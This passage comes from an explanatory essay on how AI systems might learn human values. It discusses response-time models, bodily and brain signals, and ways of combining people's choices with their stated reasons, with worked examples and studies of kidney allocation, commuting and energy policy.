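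Forced choices also hide the difference between not caring and being torn. A person may not care whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but agonize over whether it should spare her mother or a thousand strangers. If she must pick, each case produces only a single choice. In an earlier set of interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, one participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent and ten years to live and a patient with no dependents and twenty years to live. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interview transcripts.

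They then simulated people who, when torn or indifferent, flipped a coin, went by their most important priority or picked the candidate most like themselves. The inferred weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights still lost, on average, at most 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst cases, which involved people who had favored candidates like themselves, the loss reached 39%.

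Letting the simulated people say "I can't decide" usually made learning faster. At one moderate level of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs to 2, compared with 0.16 for idealized forced answers. Real people may use the option to avoid thinking, which the simulation did not model.

### Good predictions from the wrong description

A model can predict someone's choices and still misdescribe how she makes them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) also studied decisions about kidneys. Earlier interviews had found people using shortcuts. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted the features in favor of each patient and chose whoever had more.

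The usual weighted sum would represent the first shortcut badly. A woman might always prefer a patient with dependents to one without, but not care whether the patient has one child or four. A weighted sum that gives each child some value could predict many of her choices, but it would favor the parent of four over the parent of one, which she might find offensive. A neural network might learn the cutoff and predict correctly, but nobody could tell from the network what her rule was.

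Cousins and colleagues instead fitted models that first simplify each feature, for example by recording whether someone has dependents rather than how many, and then combine the results. These models predicted choices at least as well as earlier ones. But when two models predict about equally well, the choices alone give little reason to believe one description over the other. The idea for these shortcuts came from asking people how they decided.

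Even a correct account of Ruth's choices would leave out what they mean to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or loyalty that both describe and judge. A ranking leaves out these concepts. "Colin above Meg" is the same ranking whether Ruth goes for rest or out of loyalty to an old friend, but her reason would affect what she did if Colin became demanding. She would start staying home if she wanted rest, but keep taking the bus if she went out of loyalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always place their values on a single scale, as a reward function requires. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to match a user's preferences.

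### Choices people make without knowing or noticing

Choices also depend on what was available and what the chooser had in mind. Economists have estimated how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons to distrust such estimates. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways that researchers can't observe, so the extra pay may be for something other than the danger. The people who take these jobs may not have typical preferences. The estimates also depend on workers weighing tiny changes in their risk of death, which people do badly. A man who takes a roofing job because nobody else is hiring reveals very little about how much he values his life.

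Inattention and weak self-control can also lead people to act against their values. Someone who believes that life is priceless can still forget to fasten a seatbelt. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences are not automatically better evidence than stated ones.

They instead had Americans read pairs of life stories, each covering a whole life from career and family to cause of death, and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death and hardship at work, among other things. Respondents did not have to judge probabilities or explain their choices, so the method could detect values they had no words for. However, the choices were hypothetical, so respondents did not have to live with the consequences.

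The researchers gave the same pairs to the AI model GPT-5.4. Its choices predicted a respondent's choices better than another respondent's did (a correlation of 0.33 versus 0.22). The prices it put on longevity and on hardship at work were within 50% of the human estimates. But these results are averages across a population, and any two respondents agreed on only 61% of the pairs. Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study cannot establish whether an AI can reveal a specific person's preferences.

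## What do response times, bodily signals and brain activity add?

Suppose Colin and Meg both invite Ruth over for the same Saturday, and she accepts Colin's invitation. Her choice shows which friend she ranks higher, but not by how much. If she answered within seconds, Meg's offer probably didn't tempt her. If she took all evening, she may have come close to accepting it. Ruth doesn't have to explain or even notice how long she took, so her timing could be evidence of a value she can't put into words. Response time is the best understood implicit signal, because psychologists have a mathematical model of how it relates to choice.

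### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision between two options as a noisy accumulation of evidence. Ruth starts at zero, undecided. Her evidence drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, which is proportional to the difference in value between the options, and random noise pushes it back and forth along the way. She decides when the total reaches a barrier at distance a from the start, on one side for Colin and on the other for Meg. A cautious person has a larger a. If the noise has a standard size of one unit, then:

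P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Here are some results:

| Caution (a) | Difference in value (v) | Picks the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

The top two rows show why a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The third shows that timing is most useful when the choice is already nearly certain, since doubling v from 2 to 4 hardly changes what the person picks but halves the time she takes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips all look alike, but a customer who skips one product instantly and hesitates before skipping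 another probably dislikes the first more.

In the bottom row, a cautious person with a strong preference takes as long, on average, as a less cautious person whose preference is a tenth as strong, so decision times alone can mislead. Their choices would distinguish them, since the cautious person picks the better option almost every time and the other only 60% of the time. It therefore helps to combine choices and times, as Li and colleagues do. They count each choice of one option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. In the model, this ratio equals v/a. It ranks one person's preferences by strength, but comparing two people also requires knowing how cautious each one is.

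The first formula is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with 2a in place of β, so the drift-diffusion model adds only its predictions about response times.

### What timing can identify

Response times can help establish which option someone prefers, as well as how strongly they prefer it. People often choose differently when they face the same options again, and economists usually treat this variation as noise around a stable preference. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that choices alone cannot reveal the stable preference unless we assume something about how the noise is distributed.

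Their 2018 working paper gives an example of how this can happen. Someone repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and her appetite for risk varies from day to day. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but on those days she prefers it only mildly, while on some of the other days she strongly prefers the gamble. Averaged over all days, the gamble is worth slightly more to her. An analyst who assumed that the noise was symmetric would conclude that the sure payment is worth more to her.

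Response times can reveal this kind of lopsidedness, because strong momentary preferences should produce quick choices. The test that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose is fairly simple. Let p be the share of occasions on which she picks x over y, and let F be the proportion of her choices of each option that she has made by time t. She prefers x if, for every t:

F(y, t) ≤ p/(1 − p) · F(x, t)

In other words, whatever time limit we set for each decision, she has picked x at least as often as y among the choices she made within it. Suppose Ruth stays at home on six Saturdays out of ten, always after long hesitation, and goes to Colin's on the other four without hesitating. Counting Saturdays suggests that she prefers staying at home. But under a short time limit, the visits to Colin outnumber the evenings at home, so the test is inconclusive, and an observer would at least know not to trust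 the count.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can even reveal preferences between options a person has never compared. If Ruth quickly chooses Colin over Meg but slowly chooses Colin over her sister, she probably rates her sister closer to Colin than she rates Meg, so she would probably choose her sister over Meg.

None of this gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An anti-rational Ruth could take as long over each choice as a rational one. The test depends on assuming that people tend to pick what they value more at the time, and do so faster when the difference is large. It also treats the average of someone's changing tastes as her true preference. She might disagree, for example if her appetite for gambling is strongest when she is drunk.

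### Does timing help with real people?

Since 2024, researchers have extended these ideas to the kind of data that companies use to train AI systems, but many of the tests have used simulated people. Li and colleagues fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then used it to simulate that participant's answers. Using response times reduced errors in identifying the simulated person's favorite option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the method to neural networks and tested it on a large collection of AI-generated images, with simulated choices and response times. Such tests show how much response times would help if people behaved as the model describes, but they don't test whether people behave that way.

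*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested real response times from 227 crowdworkers who compared answers written by AI systems. Because some workers are faster than others, the method assumes only that a worker's quicker choices reflect stronger preferences than the same worker's slower ones. With simulated times, it matched a choice-only model while using 61% to 83% of the data. With the real times it performed poorly, and it did better when the times were replaced with the workers' own reports of whether each preference was slight or clear. Any link between time and preference strength may have been hidden because the workers were also explaining and categorizing their choices, and because long answers take longer to read.

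*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result about estimating the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group. Choices alone can mislead because a choice by someone who barely cares looks the same as one by someone who cares a lot. Echenique and colleagues proved that adding response times solves this problem, even if each person chooses only once, provided that everybody is equally cautious. They then tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The estimate that used response times was closer in direction to the group's average preference, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was small, and the choices were simple ones between amounts and dates.

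*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a new person's choices cannot adapt correctly to every possible person, but a model also given response times can. The proof again assumes that people's decisions follow a drift-diffusion process.

Mouse movements and gaze can help predict which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked online workers' mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking while they questioned chatbots. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, models given only the text predicted the user's preferred answer about 55% of the time. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, partly because users have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

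The 64% may be too high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. The measurements are also ambiguous. Someone may linger over an answer because she likes it or because she can't follow it.

Chang and colleagues trained their model to predict which answer users would say they preferred. Such a model could save users the trouble of giving feedback, but if a user misreports what she cares about, it would learn to reproduce her mistake. This also limits its use for finding values that people cannot articulate.

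### Skin responses and the Iowa Gambling Task

The most famous evidence that bodily signals can reflect a value before the person can state it comes from a card game. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people store links between situations and the bodily changes that accompanied them, and that these links later help guide decisions. *Unconscious knowledge* describes this idea, the somatic marker hypothesis, as a scientific account of "gut feeling".

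Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test it. Players draw cards from four decks without knowing what the decks contain. Every ten cards from deck A or B win 1,000 in play money but lose 1,250, while every ten from deck C or D win 500 and lose 250. As *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* recounts, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, kept preferring A and B.

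Bechara and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. They reported that healthy players had stronger skin responses before drawing from the bad decks, and that these appeared before the players could explain a good strategy. If that is right, a skin sensor could detect that a player had learned something about the decks while she still said she had no idea how they worked.

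But this conclusion depends on how carefully researchers asked players what they knew. Bechara and colleagues had asked broad, open questions about what players knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the task with detailed questions, including what players thought of each deck and what they expected it to pay. Players who were choosing well could usually report enough knowledge to justify their choices, and could do so much earlier than the original study suggested.

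In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured players' skin conductance and, in the same experiment, tested their knowledge of the decks with questions after every ten cards. Players' choices improved after they had learned about the decks, and the improvement did not depend on their skin responding differently to good and bad decks.

*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis regard none of the criticisms as fatal and cite other kinds of evidence. It also argues that critics seem to assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. Damasio's theory allows the brain to use a stored link without the body reacting again, so a flat skin reading would not prove that no marker was involved. This makes the theory harder to refute and a skin sensor less useful for finding markers.

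Bodily reactions can help identify values people cannot articulate if they provide evidence that good questions would miss. It does not matter much whether they also cause decisions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that bodily reactions play no important part in producing emotions, but a reaction that follows a feeling can still be evidence of it. In this task, much of the apparent advantage of skin responses came from asking participants vague questions. Similarly, Morris and colleagues' participants described their choices well when a table named the attributes. Before concluding that Ruth cannot say what she likes about Colin's company, someone should ask her about specific parts of it.

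### Predicting choices from brain activity

Brain recordings could be useful when there is no choice to observe. Ruth has never had to choose between Colin and a job abroad, but she could look at a picture of each life. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) scanned people who were looking at snacks but not choosing between them, and fitted a model relating this brain activity to choices. The model predicted choices about new items and by new groups of people well enough for the researchers to consider the approach feasible.

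The method still needs observed choices to start with, because nobody can tell from a scan alone which pattern of activity means that a person values something. Even if scans predicted the gambler's next bet, they would not show whether it was a lapse. The method also assumes that the link between brain activity and value found for snacks holds for other decisions, which is a large assumption for one like whether to take a job abroad.

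Recordings of a single person are also often noisy. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) compared people's EEG, a recording of electrical activity from sensors on the scalp, with how pleasant or unpleasant some material was. Averaging the recordings of more than a hundred people gave a correlation of 0.87. For one person's response to one item, the correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. The average can show that scalp recordings contain information about pleasantness, but someone trying to help Ruth has only her recordings.

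### Training AI systems on brains and faces

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use such recordings as feedback for AI systems. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at people who know what they want but struggle to speak or type, such as some people with the nerve disease ALS. Ten healthy volunteers each read 130 descriptions, looked at an AI-generated image of each, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best model identified the answer from the EEG about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only brain activity that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, which makes it less likely that the model was detecting finger movement.

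In the full system, when the EEG reading is "unsatisfied", an AI model rewrites the description and the person's response is tested again. The EEG indicates whether she is satisfied but not what she would change, so the model's changes are guesses.

The 81% comes from fairly easy cases. Volunteers rated every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues discarded trials where the ratings disagreed, because mixed feelings do not produce a distinct signal. Those are some of the most important trials for finding values people can't report. Some images also contained obvious mistakes, such as the wrong number of objects, so the EEG may partly have reflected volunteers noticing an error rather than liking or disliking the picture.

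Other researchers use the brain's reaction to errors as a training signal. When people see something go wrong, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that these responses are involuntary, so people can give feedback without stopping what they are doing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles such as a cereal box. At each step, a model estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the robot received a reward of 1 − p on top of its rewards for doing the task. It learned about as well as a robot trained with detailed, hand-designed rewards. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*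 (2025) reports that this feedback sped up learning with recordings from nearly all of 12 people, including some whose signals were hard to decode.

However, Kim replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, so none of them were responding to the robot arm's movements. The results show that a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that it learned how far from the cereal box those people would have wanted it to stay.

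Faces are easier to record than brain activity, since most laptops have a camera. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) explores language-model tutoring that takes account of a student's expression. It cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which challenges the assumption that facial movements reliably reveal emotions. A student may frown because she is confused or concentrating, or because the sun is in her eyes. A tutor that responded to every frown with an easier explanation might interrupt students who were concentrating.

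### Why the signals are ambiguous

Many bodily signals mainly track arousal (how stirred up someone is), which can be pleasant or unpleasant. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, the bad decks have bigger wins as well as bigger losses, so a player who sweats before drawing from one may be dreading the loss or hoping for the win. Similarly, the widened pupils in Grassi and colleagues' experiment were a sign that people had noticed a swap, but did not reveal which photograph they liked.

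Even a signal that clearly indicates an unpleasant emotion may not show that someone wants to avoid what is causing it. People pay to be frightened by horror films, and a system that monitored their hearts and faces might stop the film just when they were enjoying it most. To interpret their fear correctly, the system would need information about whether they had chosen the film, and perhaps whether they would recommend it to friends. Similarly, if Ruth decided that she should move abroad and then felt afraid of going, detecting her fear would not settle whether she should trust the fear or her earlier judgment.

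A strong pull towards something is also different from enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls these wanting and liking, and has found that they depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, will not seek food and can starve beside it. But if an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, they still lick their lips as other rats do. The reverse can happen in addiction, when someone craves a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

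This matters particularly for response times. If the gambler bets without hesitating, the drift-diffusion model would imply that she values betting much more than going home. But she might bet quickly out of eagerness or habit and still get little pleasure from it. Similarly, someone who opens a social media app as soon as she sits down may be slower to pick up a novel she would enjoy more. Speed is better evidence of what attracts people than of what they like, and neither is the same as what they care about.

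Tests of implicit attitudes show how hard it can be to draw conclusions about individuals. In an implicit association test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, using the same key for two categories. Someone who is faster when "insect" shares a key with "unpleasant" than when it shares one with "pleasant" supposedly has a negative attitude towards insects, even if she denies it. But when people take the same test twice, their scores typically correlate at only around 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who score above average the first time would score below average the second time. Scores may still be informative about the average attitude of a large group, but it would be risky to tell someone what she secretly feels based on one result.

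Repeating a measurement can reduce this kind of noise. If a single test has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four should have a reliability of about 0.8. But repetition does not make a signal less ambiguous. Someone could measure a filmgoer's racing heart a hundred times and still not know whether she was enjoying herself.

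## How can choices and stated reasons be combined in one estimate?

An observer would learn more by asking the filmgoer whether she would recommend the film than by measuring her heart rate again, because one kind of evidence can settle what another leaves open. When the two disagree, someone has to decide how much each should count. Researchers in AI and economics usually do this by assigning a number to the reliability of each source.

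### One formula for choices and words

The Boltzmann formula, which links the probability of a choice to its value for the chooser, also works for acts that don't look like choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied it to robots that learn what people want. A woman who hits a robot's off switch has chosen that over letting it carry on. If she gives it an instruction, she has chosen those words over others she could have used. Even a spotless carpet is evidence, because people must have chosen to walk around it. In each case, the better an act fits what the person values, the more probable it is:

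P(act | value) ∝ exp(β · fit)

Here β is a reliability parameter for how closely we assume this kind of evidence follows the person's values. Choices and statements can have different βs.

To apply the formula, an observer also needs a list of the other things the person could have done. If someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water," the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted that would probably have said "Stand still," so the instruction suggests that the speaker wants the robot to go somewhere and stay dry. This reasoning can go wrong with inarticulate values. If Ruth has no words for company that asks nothing of her, she could not have mentioned it, and an observer who thinks she could have will read too much into her silence.

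Suppose Colin and Meg have both invited Ruth over, and an observer thinks two values are equally likely to guide her choice. Value A is undemanding company, and value B is a good laugh. If Ruth holds A, an afternoon with Colin fits better by 1.4 units. If she holds B, an afternoon with Meg, who is funnier, fits better by 0.4 units. Ruth picks Colin, a choice to which the formula, with β set to 1, gives a probability of about 0.8 under A and about 0.4 under B.

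A colleague asks why, and she says that he makes her laugh. Suppose she would say this with a probability of 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the observer multiplies:

| | If she holds A | If she holds B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks Colin | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Says he makes her laugh | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Does both | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The result is a tie. The observer now has two pieces of evidence about Ruth and is no closer to knowing what she values.

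But the 0.3 and 0.6 were assumptions about how reliable her explanation is. Here is what happens if the observer trusts it more or less:

| Trust in her explanation | Says it under A | Says it under B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Low | 0.45 | 0.55 | 62% |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 67% |

Ruth does and says the same things in every row, so the answer depends on what the observer assumes about her reliability. The bottom row is right if Nisbett and Wilson's account fits her. If she explains her friendships with whatever reason sounds plausible, she will talk about jokes whichever value she holds, so her explanation gives no evidence of which value that is.

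Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know what the person values. Jeon and colleagues state this as a condition of their method, but it often fails. Suppose Ruth gives the same explanation to five colleagues, and the observer moderately trusts each telling. Each telling halves the odds of A, and by the fifth the probability of A has fallen to about 6%, even though the four repetitions add almost no evidence. Forty trips to Colin's would mislead the observer in the same way if Ruth went out of habit after the first few. A stated reason may also be partly a product of the choice it explains, since people in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had not made.

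### How reliable is each source?

Many systems that learn from people use the same β, often 1, for every kind of evidence without checking it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when β is wrong by simulating people who gave a robot feedback about where it should go on a grid of colored squares. The robot often learned the wrong goal when it overestimated how reliable people were. Underestimating their reliability did much less damage.

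The formula explains why. If β is 1, a person should pick the option that is one unit worse by her own values about 27% of the time, so seeing her do it is weak evidence about what she wants. If β is 5, this should happen less than 1% of the time, and an observer who saw it would conclude almost immediately that she actually preferred the option she picked. An observer who assumes a β that is too low draws conclusions too cautiously, but if the person never makes mistakes, her true values will still be among those that best explain her choices.

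This is useful advice for handling people's explanations. Someone who doesn't know how well Ruth understands her friendships should give her explanation less weight. But the same goes for her choices, so the advice doesn't help decide which to favor when they conflict.

Ghosal and colleagues measured the reliability of people's feedback by giving them a known goal and finding the β that best fitted how well their feedback matched it. They then used that β to interpret feedback about other goals. Seven volunteers gave two kinds of feedback, comparing two routes and steering a route themselves with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the steering but made no difference for the comparisons, which people already did almost perfectly.

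The fitted number could also partly correct for some predictable biases, such as a simulated person's tendency to look only at immediate rewards. It didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about outcomes. The procedure also requires a goal that the experimenter can assign, and an experimenter can't assign a volunteer a value she can't articulate and then measure how well she explains it. A researcher could measure how well people describe their reasons for choosing a flat, as Morris and colleagues did, and assume that they describe their friendships about as well, but the estimate would then depend mostly on that assumption.

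### Comparing surveys with behavior

Economists who forecast travel can observe which trips people take, but not how people would respond to a train that doesn't run yet. They can ask, but the answers may be noisy or biased. To estimate how reliable such answers are, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, fitted a single model to commuters' actual travel and their stated intentions. They found that the intentions helped predict what people would do, provided the model corrected for biases and errors in those intentions.

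The correction depends on assuming that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in real life, but with a different amount of noise. Suppose that in real trips an extra hour reduces an option's appeal by 0.6 and an extra 1,000 yen reduces it by 0.3, so an hour is worth 2,000 yen. In the survey, the figures are 0.3 and 0.15. An hour is still worth 2,000 yen, but both effects are half as strong because, in this kind of model, more noise makes the effects smaller. Economists call the ratio of the survey effects to the real-trip effects the scale parameter, μ, which here is 0.5. It has the same role as β, but researchers estimate it from the data, whereas our observer had to guess how far to trust Ruth's explanation.

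A Japanese railway ran 26 trains a day along one route, and the four with better carriages were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car travelers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) combined passengers' actual trips with their rankings of train, bus and car under hypothetical changes. The estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the hypothetical answers seemed about as reliable as the real trips.

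They based their forecast on real behavior wherever possible. They estimated people's general liking for trains, buses and cars from actual trips, because the survey gave different figures, and used the survey to estimate the appeal of the better carriages. They predicted that increasing the number of upgraded trains to 13 a day would add about 290,000 rail trips a year, compared with about 12,000 for cutting the journey time by 10%.

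However, the study shows how assuming shared trade-offs can go wrong. An hour on a business trip was worth about 1,500 yen based on real trips, about 400 yen based on the survey, and 560 yen in the joint model. The effect of travel time was imprecise in all three models, so the gap may be due to chance. But if people really do weigh time differently when they answer surveys, 560 yen describes neither their behavior nor their answers. The method handles a person who expresses her values less clearly in words than in choices, but it isn't built for Ruth, whose words and choices point to different values.

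Joint estimation also doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it only compares one source with another. If people's words and choices misrepresented their values in the same way, the two would agree perfectly.

Researchers still use the approach. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, combined more than 80,000 phone-tracked trip observations from 100 people with about 622 answers to hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios let them include electric options that did not appear in the recorded trips. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, extended the approach to people's ratings of a service, which they treated as signs of hidden attributes that affect choice. This comes closer to recovering values people cannot articulate. A traveler might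 never give comfort as a reason for taking the train, but her ratings of the seats and the noise could show that it matters to her.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, drop the assumption that people make the same trade-offs when they say what they would choose as when they actually choose. Instead, they use what people say to sort them into types. For example, two job-seekers might estimate their chances of accepting various jobs. One says 90% for every job, and the other says 90% when the pay is good and 10% when it isn't. Both may be exaggerating, but the second clearly cares more about pay.

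Méango and colleagues applied this to Americans nearing retirement, who had estimated in 2016 how likely they were to be working in two years if they were in good health and if they were in poor health. By 2018, some people who had given the same answers were in poor health and others were not. Comparing them shows how much poor health affects work among people who gave those answers, and averaging these comparisons across everyone gives an overall effect. The 2016 answers alone implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect was smaller in both people's actual behavior and the combined estimate. The method requires that the answers capture any hidden traits that affect both health and work. If the answers and the behavior come from different groups of people, the method gives a range instead of a single figure.

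So a statement can be informative without being true. If people who attribute their friendships to jokes tend to behave alike, Ruth's explanation will help predict what she does, even if jokes have nothing to do with why she does it. But the method estimates averages over many people and leaves the hidden traits unnamed, so we could not use it to learn what Ruth cares about.

### When the sources contradict each other

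People's choices can contradict the values they state simply because their judgments are noisy. Suppose a woman thinks a lottery ticket is worth about $20, but her judgment varies by a few dollars from one moment to the next. She might turn down $21 for the ticket and then, an hour later, say that it is worth $18. Noise alone would explain this mismatch. But according to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), economists have mostly taken such mismatches to mean either that people have no stable preferences or that at least one way of asking them gives biased answers. The paper assesses those claims by modeling the noise both in choosing and in stating a value.

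Other contradictions are too large and too regular to be noise. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast because it is healthy but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from her choices will be just as confident that she wants cake. At least one of these systems rests on a bad assumption. Alice may talk about toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

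Multiplying the probabilities can then produce nonsense. Suppose a system also considers the possibility that Alice barely cares what she eats:

| | Wants cake | Wants toast | Barely cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of her choices | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Probability of her statement | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Both multiplied | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.04 |

If the three possibilities started out equally likely, the system would now assign a 68% probability to Alice barely caring. Neither source suggested this, and it comes out as most likely only because neither quite ruled it out. The system would therefore treat Alice as indifferent when she may be painfully torn between health and pleasure.

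Krasheninnikov and colleagues think a system in this position should become less certain. Their method starts with two sets of values, one inferred from each source. It simulates someone who acts sometimes on one set and sometimes on the other, in many different proportions. For each proportion, it finds a single set of values that would lead to the same mixture of behavior. The system ends up with a spread of possibilities between "wants cake" and "wants toast". Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that acting on any of these would serve Alice's true values at least as well as acting on the worse of the two original sets.

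The method was tested in a simulated kitchen, where a robot could turn flour into dough and then turn the dough into cake or toast, but could not undo either step. If one source favors cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough, which both require, and then wait for more information. The method was less likely than simpler ways of combining the sources to let one source overwhelm the other, but the robot sometimes did nothing at all.

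In another version of the kitchen example, the robot can also make pasta straight from flour, and both sources give pasta a small value. If each source is wrong about the food it ranks highest, Alice really wants pasta, and a robot that has made dough has wasted the flour. A more cautious variant of the method leaves the flour alone in case this happens. This is safer if both sources are partly wrong, but it delays Alice's food if she wants cake or toast.

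Both versions build every possibility from what the two sources contain, so they miss any value that can't be built that way. Suppose Alice orders the cake because the café that sells it is the only quiet place near her office. No mixture of wanting cake and wanting toast would include her desire for quiet. Widening the uncertainty protects people from an overconfident system, but someone still has to propose the missing value.

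### A survey in which words overrode choices

Another way to handle a conflict between choices and stated reasons is to decide in advance which takes priority. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested this with a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the northern Netherlands. In spring 2020, 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead, leaving things to the market or having residents do it themselves. They could also explain their choices in writing, and 876 did, giving 3,229 reasons.

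The Dutch participants explained a decision they had just made, which has an advantage over answering a general questionnaire about values. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) argues that abstract questions about values tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers.

Four annotators had marked the values they found in the written reasons. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues used the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They built a table, which they call a value-option matrix, with a row for each value and a column for each policy. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the policy and 0 if it isn't. Everyone started with the same matrix, in which a value counted as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the written reasons for that policy mentioned it.

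The matrix turns the points a person gives to policies into a ranking of values. For example, a resident might give 70 points to residents doing it themselves and 30 to the market. Each value's score is the sum of the points she gave to the policies it is relevant to. She then writes a reason for her first choice, "We should decide this ourselves," which mentions only self-determination.

| Value | Residents do it themselves | The market decides | Score from points | Score after her reason |
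|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Based on her points alone, self-determination is tied for last. But it is the only value she mentions, so the method assumes that the values ranked above it did not influence her first choice, and changes their cells in that column from 1 to 0. This leaves self-determination tied for first. Another rule breaks ties in favor of values the person has mentioned, so self-determination ranks first.

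Nature and landscape comes second, although she never mentioned it. It keeps its 70 points only because it wasn't initially ranked above self-determination, so its score reflects the arithmetic more than her values.

Liscio and colleagues compared five methods. One used only the points, and another only counted how often each value appeared in a person's reasons. A third started from the points and used the reasons to break ties. The fourth let reasons override points, as in the example. The fifth handled reasons that differed between policies. If someone supported one policy for the sake of leadership and another for self-determination, it counted each value only for the policy the person had linked it to. They also ran the last three in sequence as a combined method.

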